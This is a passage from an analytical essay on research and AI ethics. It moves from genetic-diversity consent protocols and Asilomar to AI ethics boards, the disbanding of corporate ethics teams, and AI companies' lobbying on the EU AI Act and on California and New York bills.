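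Consent also doesn't control how other people use the results. Elgabsi (2021), in *The ‘ethic of knowledge’ and responsible science*, gives the example of a Finnish far-right group that in 2015 used a historian's reinterpretation of Cavalli-Sforza's published genetic comparisons to argue that Finns were racially pure. The problem would be the same even if every Finnish donor had consented freely. Elgabsi finds that the project's defenders tended to treat racism as a misuse of sound data, and ethical difficulties as something for a committee to resolve. Neither response requires geneticists to ask whether comparing peoples in this way is a good idea.

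In 2011 Reardon extended the argument to the International Haplotype Map Project, or HapMap, a later survey of human genetic variation. The part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that ran the Human Genome Project had proposed HapMap in 1997. The project began in 2002 and covered far fewer populations than the Paris collection. Its organisers considered ethics from the earliest design stages but promised only "group consultation", and Greely says he never knew what that meant. In passages that Green quotes, Reardon writes that systems of ethics play a key part in "eliding fundamental social and political issues". In her view, both projects treated ethics as something to add to the science, even though choosing and labelling human groups was an ethical act from the start.

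The HapMap case broadens her argument but makes it harder to test, because ethics may still be an addition even when it comes early. In 1999, two of the Diversity Project's critics, the Indigenous rights activist Debra Harry and the anthropologist Jonathan Marks, proposed that Indigenous people should decide which genetic questions researchers study. This standard is clearer because an observer could tell whether a project had met it. The Diversity Project would have failed it, even if its researchers had followed the protocol perfectly.

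Reardon and several colleagues later found firmer evidence in the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project itself. When the project's first director, James Watson, announced the programme in 1988, some bioethicists immediately feared that it would serve as a "shield" against public criticism. *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes how the programme's scope then shrank. After a bestselling book claimed in 1994 that races differed in intelligence test scores, the programme's working group wanted to publish a rebuttal and commission a volume on the genetics of behaviour. Watson's successor, Francis Collins, and his staff delayed the rebuttal and vetoed the volume, arguing that the genome project had nothing to do with race. The group's chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996, and a reorganisation left the programme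 with little power to recommend policy.

Later ethics researchers worked inside large medical studies. In a $30 million study of screening for hemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body stores too much iron, the funder set the ethical questions in advance: whether patients accepted the test, whether they suffered discrimination, and how the results affected their families. The researchers did not hear from people who might have refused screening, and they could not question whether the study should go ahead.

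Their work still had some effect. Experts advised against screening the general population, partly because of the ethical concerns and partly because the medical benefits were uncertain. Ethics research with a narrow remit can evidently help stop a policy, at least when the medical evidence for it is also weak.

### The organisers' defence

Greely, who reviewed Reardon's book for Science in 2005, had long complained that critics ignored the protocol. In a 1999 article that Brodwin quotes, he said that they accused the project, without proof, of things it was committed to avoiding. The best example dates from 1995, when the US government patented a cell line from the Hagahai, a people of Papua New Guinea. The Diversity Project had no part in this. Greely says that he told RAFI so at length, and that RAFI blamed the project in a press release anyway. He also says that the anthropologist arranged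 the patent to secure any royalties for the Hagahai.

The Diversity Project's organisers blame other scientists even more than activists for its lack of money. Collins had run NIH's genome centre for only a few weeks when he testified about the project to a Senate committee in April 1993. He supported its goals but said the Human Genome Project could not easily take it on without more funding. He also asked whether "the Third World" would feel exploited. King notes that NIH's budget was rising at the time. When Collins and two colleagues called for their own survey of genetic variation in 1997, they did not mention the Diversity Project.

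King also suggests, "cynically and in retrospect", that the project was a safe target for ethicists who relied on Human Genome Project grants, because they could criticise it without offending their funder. Ochigame says something similar about industry money in AI ethics, but here the complaint comes from scientists who were themselves criticised. Neither King nor Greely tallies who received grants and what they wrote.

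In *Human Genome Diversity Project* (2014), an entry in the encyclopedia Bioethics, Marks instead attributes the failure to get federal money mainly to the organisers' "reluctance and inability" to deal with the ethical and political issues. He says they dismissed the people who raised these issues, and he quotes Cavalli-Sforza's complaint that any sensible person could see the research was important. Neither account comes from a neutral party, since Marks had opposed the project at the time, and Ramachandran and Rosenberg both trained in Feldman's laboratory and built their early careers on the project's data.

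The two explanations are compatible. A funder that wanted to protect its own programme had less reason to fund a rival project that also faced accusations of colonialism. But the ethical objections cannot be the whole explanation, because HapMap went ahead even though it made a weaker promise to the groups it studied.

Greely is proud of the protocol and thinks it played a small part in getting studied communities more involved in research, though he admits he cannot prove it. The timing is at least consistent with his view. In *Bridging the Divide between Genomic Science and Indigenous Peoples*, Jacobs, Roffenbender and colleagues compared 12 sets of research guidelines issued between 1996 and 2007. The guidelines of the mid-1990s rarely recommended consulting communities, whereas the recent ones from state-run bodies all called for community as well as individual approval on issues such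 as later uses of data. Brodwin likewise wrote in 2005 that group consent was close to becoming routine. The protocol may therefore have raised the standard for other projects, although it failed to save its own.

### The Navajo Nation's moratorium

In 2002, the year the Paris collection opened and HapMap began, the Navajo Nation Council banned all genetic research within its jurisdiction. The ban was to last until the council amended the Navajo Nation Health Research Code, which sets the conditions for health research there. Jacobs and colleagues report that the ban was still in force in 2010. They do not interpret it as a permanent rejection, because the council wanted to inform the Navajo public about genetics before settling on a policy.

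The Diversity Project's protocol would also have required the council's permission, but it let the scientists choose when to ask, which project to ask about and what information to provide, and they could have rewritten it if they found it inconvenient. The moratorium applied to every researcher, including those who had never heard of group consent. The Navajo people's elected government had made the rule, and only that government could lift it. The council had also decided in advance who could speak for the Navajo about research on their land.

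This solution has limits. A territorial ban does not cover Navajo people who live elsewhere, or samples that researchers already hold. Most of the peoples on the Diversity Project's list had no government that their state would recognise, so their organisations often turned to the United Nations. A ban may also keep people from medical benefits. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* describes two competing complaints about genetic research, that it leaves Indigenous people out and that it exploits those it includes. A moratorium addresses the exploitation but risks making the exclusion worse. At the 2009 meeting that Jacobs and colleagues describe, speakers from developing countries worried that their people would miss out on new treatments, as they had missed out on earlier technologies.

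### Asilomar, 1975

The biologists at Asilomar faced a threat closer to the one technology companies face today. They had learned to move pieces of DNA from one species to another, and members of the public were demanding a say in whether and how they did it. The participants agreed on principles that included a ban on such work with highly dangerous germs. Many molecular biologists still cite the meeting as proof that scientists can govern themselves responsibly.

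The historian Susan Wright disagrees. In her 2001 account, on which Green relies, the organisers kept biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, which left mostly the danger of a laboratory accident. By defining the problem as technical, they made it one that only biologists could credibly discuss. Wright finds more self-interest than altruism in what participants said at the time, since they realised that a meeting that made no concessions would invite strict outside regulation.

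Some scientists objected at once. Karabin and colleagues recount that the activist group Science for the People, in an open letter to the conference, compared it to asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes. The comparison is a little unfair, because biologists were best able to judge whether an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. But they had no special knowledge about whether anyone should alter human beings, which was one of the subjects they left out.

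In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held an AI conference at the same centre. The conference produced 23 "Asilomar AI Principles". Green calls this an ironic parallel.

### How far the comparison holds

Green's comparison works best in showing how ethics procedures address some parts of a problem and leave out others. He likens computer scientists' work on fairness to the biologists' concentration on laboratory safety. He also likens the removal of "red lines" from the European Commission's AI guidelines to the exclusion of biological warfare at Asilomar. The Diversity Project fits the comparison too, since its researchers could have obtained every signature the protocol required without discussing who had drawn up the list of populations, just as a company can test its software for bias without discussing whether the police should use it.

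The protocol differs in an important way from Ochigame's moderate laws, which adjust a technology while its use continues. It let any community refuse and obliged the researchers to leave if one did. Google's 2018 principles gave no such veto to people whom drones might film. A fairness test is a much weaker concession than group consent, so Reardon's criticism applies to it more strongly.

The comparison is less convincing on motive. The Diversity Project was noncommercial, and its organisers spent years on it with very little money. Still, their careers and their field depended on access to samples, and Brodwin concludes that they wrote the protocol chiefly because opponents had begun to shut the project down, not to advance ethical theory. But he rejects the idea that the protocol shows scientists co-opting ethics, because following it would have made their work harder and sometimes impossible.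 A company that wanted only to look responsible would be unlikely to adopt such demanding rules.

The project also complicates Green's suggestion that ethics protects those who adopt it, because the protocol satisfied almost none of the critics. Brodwin argues that this was because the scientists offered better rules for research, while the activists wanted recognition as sovereign peoples and a reckoning with colonial history. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a code stops a campaign by giving people part of what they would gain from a law. The protocol gave the activists very little of what they wanted, so they had no reason to stop.

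The project was also unusually easy to block. It needed money from public agencies and blood from thousands of donors, so its opponents could succeed by making both hard to get. Delay hurt the scientists and helped their critics, whereas it usually helps a technology company, which can keep selling its product in the meantime. The biologists at Asilomar were in a position similar to that of a technology company. They already had the technique and the laboratories, and mainly needed politicians to leave them alone.

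## Ethics boards and ethics staff: who sits on them and what they can stop

Few ethics bodies in the technology industry can stop anything as directly as a community could have under the Diversity Project's protocol. Their power depends on who can bring them a concern, who decides, whether the decision can halt a product, and what happens if managers ignore it.

### The European Commission's expert group

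Smuha (2025) explains in *The European Union's AI Act* that the European Commission was resisting calls for new AI laws when it appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. The EU's data protection regulation had just taken effect, and companies warned that further rules would hold Europe back. The Commission therefore asked the group for voluntary ethics guidelines. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar, coordinated the group's work for the Commission, so she knows this history well but is not a detached observer.

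The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, complained about its composition. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) listed 23 members from companies, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society, and noted that only four of the 52 were philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry members, half the group, because they included trade associations. By their count, the software company SAP had three representatives: an employee, the trade association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

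The way the group made decisions probably mattered more than the number of philosophers in it. Its timetable called for consensus on the main chapters, so any large bloc could hold up a passage it disliked. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting the "red lines". After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

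Company representatives then got the term removed, as Bietti also recounts. The final guidelines of April 2019 discuss "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, had made sure the red lines were removed. The group's December 2018 draft had already been fairly mild on some of these subjects. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Commission Proposes Ethical Guidelines for AI* (2019), the draft asked developers who scored citizens in a limited setting to explain the procedure and, ideally, let people opt out.

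Ethicists, as well as industry, got text removed. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as machines that become conscious or independent of people. Two other ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if it stayed, and the group cut it to a footnote. Consensus makes a passage easier to delete than to keep, because a few determined opponents can block it, and strict limits on AI were always likely to attract such opponents.

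In an opinion article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. His more serious charge was that companies and politicians organise ethical debates to delay or replace regulation. Klöver and Fanta offer some evidence of delay. The group also had to advise on legislation, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. The pause lasted months and may have had more to do with an overloaded timetable than with strategy, though companies that opposed new laws had little reason to object to it.

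### How the red lines returned

The group's second document was bolder. In June 2019 it called for new legal safeguards, including a precautionary approach to AI that posed "unacceptable" risks, and said that public bodies should have to follow the guidelines. ALLAI, an organisation whose founders helped write the document, lists a ban on mass scoring of individuals first among the highlights in its announcement, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The digital rights group Access Now thought the recommendations aimed above all to spread AI as fast as possible, but it welcomed this ban and the call for criteria for red lines. Within three months, the group had revived the idea of red lines, which it had dropped from the guidelines.

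A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised AI legislation. Smuha writes that nobody will ever know whether the group's advice prompted her. The Commission's first outline, a white paper of February 2020, proposed obligations for "high-risk" AI inspired by the guidelines but ignored the advice on unacceptable risks. Two ethicists from the group complained in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission had not listened to its own experts (*Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*). The bill of April 2021 did prohibit some uses, and the AI Act became law in 2024.

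The documents leave little doubt that the guidelines influenced the Act. In its impact assessment for the bill, the European Commission dated its preparations from the group's appointment in 2018. The Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 7*, asks for the rules on high-risk AI to take the guidelines into account, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 27* lists their seven principles, which include human oversight, data governance and transparency. Smuha describes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as akin to those in the guidelines. The red lines had a more mixed fate:

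| Red line that Metzinger and Bergmann drafted | Treatment in the AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Banned if it leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting |
| Identifying people by their faces | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions for some searches, threats and serious crimes |
| AI that conceals what it is | Allowed in general, with transparency duties for some systems |
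| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which does not cover military AI |

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that ethics guidelines prevent legislation. Voluntary guidelines supplied much of the content of a binding law, and legislators enacted versions of two limits that company representatives had kept out of the guidelines. The evidence supports corporate codes less strongly, because the Commission, unlike a company, could propose a bill whenever it wanted.

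The Act's bans have also fared better than the rules that came from the guidelines. The first bans have applied since February 2025, but the requirements for high-risk systems still do not apply. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended their deadlines in July 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the Act's main list of high-risk uses. The Omnibus also added bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. More than seven years after the expert group published its seven requirements, companies can still treat most of them as voluntary.

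Smuha doubts that the requirements will achieve much even then. The Act lets a company judge for itself whether its system belongs in the high-risk category, and companies will carry out many of the compliance checks on their own products. On this account, the law keeps some of the self-regulation it was supposed to replace.

### Google's external council

In March 2019, while the Commission's experts were finishing their guidelines, Google set up an outside council. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members, including Floridi, and said they would consider difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition. Google planned four meetings that year and a public summary of the discussions. Walker did not mention any way for employees to raise concerns with the council, or any duty for Google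 to act on its advice.

Google's ethics council lasted nine days. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on gay and transgender people, immigrants and the environment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Time reported that another member declined the invitation within a week. On 4 April Google said that the council "can’t function as we wanted" and closed it before it had met.

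With a less divisive membership, the council would have lasted longer but had hardly any more power. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, point out that its members were unpaid volunteers whose advice Google's product teams could ignore. They propose a test for distinguishing a working ethics office from a symbolic one, based on a 1971 theory of power inside organisations. An office has power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, if nobody else could easily do its work, and if it is central to what other units do. Closing such an office would disrupt the company, whereas Google carried on as before after closing its council.

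An ethics office could pass the test and still do users little good. A company might depend on its ethics office because the office is skilled at getting risky products approved, so an outsider would also want to know what it had refused. But the test explains well why the petition worked and the council could not have. Google needs its engineers, who are hard to replace, and management had already made concessions to them over Project Maven.

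### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google also employed its own critics. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led its Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru, four Google colleagues and a University of Washington researcher wrote a paper about the ethics of large language models, the kind of system that now powers chatbots. Fortune (2020) reported that Google asked Gebru to withdraw it. By early December she had left the company, and she and Google disagree about how.

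Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed an email from Timnit Gebru and one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared their paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. He said the reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including naming everyone consulted about the paper, and Google accepted her resignation.

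In an email written before she left, Gebru said that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months the policy staff only asked for updates. Then she got a few hours' notice of a meeting, where her manager's manager told her to retract the paper. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she could not find out who had written them. She denied resigning and said that Google fired her. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that, by her account, she had asked to negotiate. Members of her team disputed Dean's claim that the paper fell below Google's standards.

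The two accounts agree that senior managers could order the paper's withdrawal and that they kept the reviewers' names from its author. Neither mentions an appeal. A company may reasonably check research that carries its name, but this paper criticised a technology that Google used in its own products, and its author could not question its reviewers. Her job was to raise concerns, yet she had no procedure for pressing one after her managers rejected it.

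Mitchell publicly criticised Gebru's dismissal, and Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* quotes her describing its effects as a "domino effect of trauma". In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network. It told Fortune (2021) that its systems had detected an account moving thousands of files to external accounts. Press reports said that she had been searching her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports that the company cited several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data. The day before, according to AFP, Google had put Marian Croak, a vice president, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI.

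Many employers would dismiss someone for copying confidential files, whatever the reason, so Mitchell's case is weaker evidence of retaliation than Gebru's. Even so, the Ethical AI team lost both its leaders in under three months. Google could enforce its code of conduct by dismissing Mitchell, but neither she nor anyone outside Google could enforce its AI principles against the company.

### What ethics staff say about their work

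For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at well-known technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Two were outspoken workers with no supervisory role, and the rest had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs. The paper calls people with this responsibility "ethics owners", because in corporate jargon a person "owns" a task they are responsible for. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) lists some ethics owners' job titles, such as responsible AI lead and civil liberties lead.

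Critics often quote the paper's remark that people in Silicon Valley routinely present ethics as a way to "stave off" regulation. Metcalf and colleagues heard this at industry events and workshops and did not report it as an interview finding, so it is unclear how many of the 17 interviewees would have agreed. Still, people were willing to say it openly among colleagues. The interviewees described something less calculated. Nearly all said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed, and one observed that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

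Their answers also suggest how a concern can go unaddressed without anyone rejecting it. Companies reward employees for revenue, product launches and clicks, and the ethics owners had trouble getting comparable measures for ethics into performance reviews. A senior research leader said that if staff see a review as a roadblock with no value, they "literally won’t do it, because they don’t have to". An executive feared that a company which followed rules that "kind of don’t even exist" would fall behind its competitors. An ethics owner therefore depends on product teams to come forward voluntarily and on senior managers to take an interest when they do.

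A formal review process may not solve the problem. Metcalf and colleagues compare the technology industry with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a case the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied. Engineers and managers there followed their risk procedures conscientiously, and in doing so gradually came to accept faults that should have alarmed them. NASA at least knew clearly what it could not tolerate, such as the loss of a crew. A technology company that reviews a series of products and finds each one slightly risky may approve them all, because nobody has specified what it would refuse.

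In 2023 Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila published a similar study of technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They found that launches took priority, that ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies use, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these employees relied on. Employees who raised concerns therefore took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Gebru, who is Black, similarly wrote in her email that life gets worse for people at Google who start to advocate for underrepresented groups. Both studies rely on people who agreed to talk to researchers and who may have been more frustrated than their colleagues.

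Codes, checklists and training courses instead ask each engineer to make better decisions. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested a code with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who each responded to 11 short scenarios that posed an ethical problem at work. The researchers told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, and gave a control group no such instruction. They observed no effect on the participants' decisions.

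With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and people may answer a survey differently from how they behave at work. The code also came from a professional society that did not employ the participants. An employer can discipline staff who break its rules, so its code might be more effective, provided that managers want it followed. But the result undermines the view that engineers mainly need to be reminded of the right principles.

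### Reviews that stopped a product

Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. Cancelled projects usually do not attract reporters the way dismissals and scandals do, so the public record probably makes internal review look less effective than it is.

In 2021, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin interviewed the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM for Reuters and uncovered several projects that the companies had rejected or restricted. Google's cloud division spent weeks discussing whether to help a financial firm decide whom to lend money to, then declined because the system might have perpetuated racial and gender bias. Google also blocked new features for analysing emotions, IBM refused a client who wanted an advanced facial recognition system, and Microsoft restricted software that imitates people's voices. In June 2022, under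 its internal Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft also began to withdraw tools it was already selling that claimed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from their face.

Panels of executives and other senior staff made the decisions that Reuters described. Unlike Google's external council, they could turn down a contract. But the same managers could later reverse a refusal without explaining themselves to anyone outside the company. The accounts also come from the people who ran the process, and none of the refused products was central to its company's business. These cases are good evidence that internal review can restrain a company's conduct, but such review does not make the company accountable to outsiders.

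Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, consulted an outside ethics board about specific products. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the company asked about a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted 8–4 against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of the announcement.

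Axon's ethics board had no power to halt the drones, but its members could embarrass the company by resigning. This worked because Axon had consulted the board about the drones, so everyone could see that it had ignored its advice. A company that never asks its board about a product avoids that risk. Members can also resign only once, and Axon lost most of its board when they did.

### Teams that companies closed

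Ethics and safety staff on the payroll have less protection than an outside board, because a company can close or merge their team in an ordinary reorganisation. Several large AI developers did so after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 intensified competition. The companies gave reporters these explanations:

| Date | Team | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft's ethics and society team | It had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in product teams and its Office of Responsible AI |
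| November 2023 | Meta's Responsible AI team | Most members would join its generative AI group and continue to support responsible development |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people | It was integrating the team more deeply into its research |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | This was a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company |

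According to all four explanations, the work would continue elsewhere. This could be true, and the change could even be an improvement. An ethicist who works with a product team every day hears about problems earlier than one in a separate department. But she also reports to managers who want the product to launch, and she no longer has colleagues whose main job is to back her up.

The best evidence about motive comes from Microsoft. The reporters Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton obtained a recording of a meeting in October 2022, when the company cut the ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven. On the recording, an executive told the team there was very high pressure from the top to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. At OpenAI, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the Superalignment team and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was a disappointed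 employee, but he knew more than most about how much support the team had received.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that "ethics washing", which concerns a company's public image, is the wrong name for cases like these. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" for a process inside the company, in which principles and review teams remain in place but lose influence over decisions as competition increases. Deadlines leave less time for review, and ethics staff can advise but not delay a launch. Responsibility may also be so scattered among legal, policy and engineering departments that nobody can settle a dispute. This can happen even when managers set up the team sincerely and have not rejected ethics.

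The remedy depends on why an ethics team lacks influence. If a company created the team purely for show, adding staff would change little. If the team once had real influence and lost it as the company raced its competitors, a rule that slowed them all equally might restore it. Microsoft looks more like the second case, since its reviewers had restricted voice imitation and emotion recognition before the race began. Its Office of Responsible AI also survived the cuts, so the company did not abandon review altogether.

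Frimpong's evidence for the general pattern is thin. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using only public documents and press reports, which one researcher coded, and Frimpong acknowledges that these cannot show how the companies made decisions internally. A bigger problem is that Frimpong selected companies that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies over AI governance, so finding both in all four is unsurprising. Showing that competition weakens ethics staff would require comparing these companies with others under less pressure, or following the same review team before and after a rival's launch and counting how many products it delayed or refused.

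## What the same companies ask of lawmakers

If competition weakens ethics staff, a law that binds every competitor should help them. A company that means to keep its promises therefore has a good reason to support such a law. The critics' fourth claim is that companies instead tend to oppose laws that would make their own promises binding. This claim is easier to check than most because companies put their positions in writing when they lobby. In September 2022, OpenAI cited its own safeguards as a reason for a lighter law, which is the most direct kind of evidence for the claim.

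### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In 2022, European legislators were considering whether the AI Act should treat general-purpose systems, which can be used for many different tasks, as high-risk. One example was OpenAI's GPT-3, a precursor of ChatGPT. The label would bring strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials that June. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes a Commission source who knew about the meeting. According to the source, the employees said they were doing all they could about the risks, but did not say that OpenAI should therefore face lighter rules.

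OpenAI came much closer to saying so in a white paper it sent to officials three months later. It wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" and said it kept customers from using the model dangerously by banning harmful uses, reviewing sign-ups, monitoring applications, and giving extra scrutiny to uses in fields such as law and medicine. It called this approach "industry-leading". In the next sentence it worried that "despite measures such as those previously outlined", the Act might cover all its general-purpose systems by default.

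The draft law would have exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system anyway. In the white paper, OpenAI objected that this would encourage companies to "turn a blind eye" to misuse, since a company that never looked for misuse would have no reason to expect it. OpenAI also proposed new wording that would exempt any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse, and took reasonable measures against it.

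The objection was a good one, but legislators could have met it by requiring every provider to look for misuse. OpenAI's wording would have let providers avoid the other requirements by looking for misuse. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Perrigo that the message was "trust us to self-regulate", and that companies refuse when anyone proposes to make their safety measures a legal minimum. The second complaint is a little unfair in the case of this document, because OpenAI did offer to write some of its practices into the law, though in place of a much longer list of duties.

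Another passage shows the risk of accepting such an offer. A parliamentary report proposed classifying systems as high-risk if they produced text that people could mistake for human writing, or realistic but misleading images. OpenAI asked legislators to rely on the Act's labelling rules instead, and said that it prohibited images of specific individuals but was exploring ways to allow some of them. Legislators who had accepted the prohibition as a reason for a lighter classification would have had no power to act when OpenAI relaxed it.

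OpenAI's public position sounded different. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. Later that month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the warning. The white paper was eight months old by then and predated ChatGPT, so the company may have changed its mind. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that European policymakers had asked for the paper and that the Act had evolved since.

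The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave the most powerful models a shorter list of duties, an approach OpenAI said it supported. OpenAI was not alone in asking for this. In *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022), the software trade association BSA and other industry groups urged legislators to leave such systems out of the Act altogether. The American government warned that the proposed duties would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible to meet, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). The white paper is therefore strong evidence that a company used its safeguards to argue for a lighter law, but much weaker evidence that this argument determined the outcome.

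The companies did not escape regulation either. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, explain that the final Act places obligations on general-purpose models and singles out the most capable ones. OpenAI tells customers in *EU AI Act* that it now publishes summaries of its training data to comply.

### Three state bills in America

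California's S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill, covered the most expensive AI models. NDTV reported that it would have required developers to ensure that they could shut a system down, take "reasonable care" that it did not cause a catastrophe, and give the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. Companies that failed to do so could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties. Seven leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already promised some of this at the White House in July 2023, when they committed to testing their models for serious dangers before release.

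OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August to its author, Senator Scott Wiener. It mainly argued that dangers such as biological weapons concern national security, so federal agencies should handle them. It also feared a "patchwork of state laws" and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. As an example of existing federal efforts, it cited the White House commitments, which it said had "reinforced our existing practices". OpenAI described these commitments as part of President Biden's executive order on AI, which made them sound more like federal rules than they were. The companies had made them three months before Biden issued the order.

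OpenAI also said it supported three bills in Congress. One would formally back the US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to resources for AI research, and the third would expand AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would require a developer to test a model.

Senator Wiener's office (2024), in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, which would require companies to carry out safety evaluations they had already promised. This was largely fair, since OpenAI mentioned the bill's safety protocols only to argue that a state should not enforce them. A company can reasonably care who enforces a rule, and a single federal regulator might know more about weapons than California's attorney general. But no such regulator existed, which weakened OpenAI's argument. President Trump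 revoked Biden's order, which OpenAI had offered as evidence of federal progress, in January 2025.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove penalties for poor safety plans where no harm had yet occurred. After legislators amended the bill, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained this caution in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers.

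The bill passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 9, as Senator Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

Wiener's next bill, S.B. 53, required less of developers. Senator Wiener's office explains in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that the bill requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Most of the companies it covered were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

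OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on S.B. 53 while it was before the California legislature. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about avoiding conflicting rules. It recommended that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both were voluntary. The European code was backed by the AI Act, but accepting a federal agreement would have let a voluntary promise replace a legal duty. Anthropic endorsed the bill the following month, arguing that it would formalise what leading developers already did and that without a law they might cut back their safety programmes to compete. Newsom signed it that September.

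New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and signed it in December. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result. Amodei's essay counts RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, which can only be true of the bill's later stages.

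| Company and bill | What it already promised or did | What the bill would require | Position and stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EU AI Act (2022) | Use policies, monitoring, reviews of misuse | High-risk duties, including traceability and human oversight | Sought an exemption, citing its own safeguards | Separate, lighter duties for general-purpose models |
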